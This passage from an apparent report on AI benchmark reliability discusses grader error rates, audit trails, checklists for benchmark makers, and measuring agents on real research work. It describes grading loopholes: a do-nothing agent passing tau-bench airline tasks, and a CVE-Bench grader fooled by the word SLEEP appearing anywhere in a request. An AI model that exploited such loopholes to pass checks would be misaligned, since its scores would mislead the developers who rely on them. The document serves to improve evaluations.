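Experts make mistakes too, and the GDPval graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If each comparison had one right answer and graders erred independently, each grader would be wrong about 18% of the time, which is no better than many test suites. But a second expert can catch the first one's mistake, whereas rerunning a flawed test usually produces the same result. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three graders would be wrong only 8% of the time.

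More graders can't remove a bias they all share, and some disagreements are about taste. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had already merged.

Expert grading takes a lot of work. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt the 220 tasks three times and collected three gradings of each attempt, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour each, these comparisons amount to roughly a year's work for one person. The researchers also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but they don't consider it a full substitute. GDPval tasks are also precisely specified, so they don't test whether a model can work out what needs doing.

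Secrecy is the more serious objection, because keeping tasks private also hides any mistakes in them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) cites Expert-SWE (Internal), a benchmark on which OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI didn't disclose the tasks or how it had checked them. The Decoder suggests that a company may also have a strategic reason to abandon a contaminated public benchmark that flatters its rivals. That is speculation about motives, but the unsolvable problems in OpenAI's own OPQA show why outsiders should be able to check a company's benchmarks.

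One simple way to find problems in a benchmark is to run its reference solutions through its own tests. DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, and Epoch AI describes its graders as checking observable behaviour rather than a specific implementation. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran all 113 reference solutions through their tests in less than an hour and for less than a dollar. At first all of them failed because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed that, four still failed. Kim could run this check only because DeepSWE's tasks and graders are public. For a private benchmark, the developer would have to give an outside auditor access.

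### Audit trails and a second score

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for all coding benchmarks, public or private. Whoever publishes a score should also report how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to limit contamination and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should also publish a separate score for that part.

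Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task. Those verdicts would, for example, let anyone who had the best model's results on SWE-Bench Pro count how many broken tasks it passed and inspect each of those passes.

A second score also shows whether the disputed tasks affect a decision. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 88% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's models hadn't flagged, compared with about 75% of the whole benchmark. With a cut-off of 70% or 90%, both scores lead to the same decision, at least before any correction for wrong patches that pass. A cut-off of 80% falls between the two scores, so the developer has to look into the flagged tasks.

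After auditors remove a benchmark's unfair tasks, the remaining tests can still accept a lot of wrong work. The remaining tasks may also be easier than the original set, if auditors mistook some hard tasks for unfair ones. Both problems would raise the score, so a score on the remaining tasks is better evidence for ruling a capability out than for ruling it in.

Publishing the trail may also let future models train on the answers, because it includes the list of names and values that hidden tests require. Benchmark makers could instead give the full list to auditors and publish only the verdicts, although readers would then have to trust the auditors.

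### Checklists for benchmark makers

Checklists can prevent some of these problems before a benchmark is released. The best known is in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). It covers whether an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, whether a pass means the agent succeeded, and how the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and none met every reporting standard.

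Some of the faults were large enough to reverse almost any decision. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Those tasks included impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an unchanged database as success. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to check for false acceptances, because it has done no work on any task it passes.

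The checklist also improved CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent sends a database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then measures the delay. The grader only checked whether the database's log contained the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request. This fault alone inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. A developer using the uncorrected benchmark might have concluded that a model had a hacking ability it lacked.

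A checklist works best for faults that someone has seen before. It is less useful for judging how much error remains, because a benchmark gets the same point for careful human review whether the reviewers caught every bad test or missed half of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 both went through careful review before release, but a developer could not get a value for α or β from either review record.

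### Measuring real work

A developer could also rely less on benchmarks and measure what agents do for its own researchers. This work is closer to what the thresholds cover, and because it is new, models can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI's figures also show change that a saturated benchmark would not detect. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without help in October 2026, up from 13% in March.

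These measurements still need a grader. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If a fifth of all cases were uncertain and the success rate on the others was 50%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The classifier has its own α and β, which OpenAI's report doesn't give.

Other figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that the work agents can't do will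 take up more of researchers' time and limit overall progress.

Timing is the biggest problem for safety decisions, because a company can measure a model's effect on real research only after its researchers have started using the model. If a threshold requires tighter security before they start, this evidence comes too late. Measurements from real work are probably most useful for checking earlier decisions, while benchmarks and supervised trials inform the first decision.

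### What a score should come with

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on a capability threshold when they design an evaluation, not after they have seen the results. The same should go for the assumptions about grading errors, because a developer who chooses α and β afterwards can often choose the decision too. Before relying on a coding score, a developer should have:

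- **The cut-off as a true success rate**, with the range of scores that would leave the decision open and what the company will do if the score falls in that range.
- **The exact conditions of the test**, including the benchmark version, agent software, time and memory limits, and number of runs.
- **Error rates for the model in question**, from a random sample of both passes and failures. The developer should publish the counts, so that nobody has to guess what a percentage is a share of.
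- **Results for a reference solution and a do-nothing agent.** The first should pass every task and the second should pass none.
- **Scores with and without the disputed tasks**, and a list of those tasks that an outside auditor can check.
- **Evidence suited to the decision.** For ruling out, this means showing that refusals and resource limits didn't cause the failures. For ruling in, it means showing that the model didn't recall or copy its solutions.

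The review of errors needn't be enormous. Suppose a model scores 60% against a cut-off of 70%, and reviewers find that the tests rejected five of a sample of 100 correct patches, each from a different task. Then β, the share of correct patches that the tests reject, is probably below about 10%, and it would have to be about 14% to reverse the decision. If the model had scored 65%, a β of about 7% could put it over the cut-off, and the same sample would be too small to rule that out. The developer would then have to review more patches, find another kind of evidence or add the safeguards anyway.
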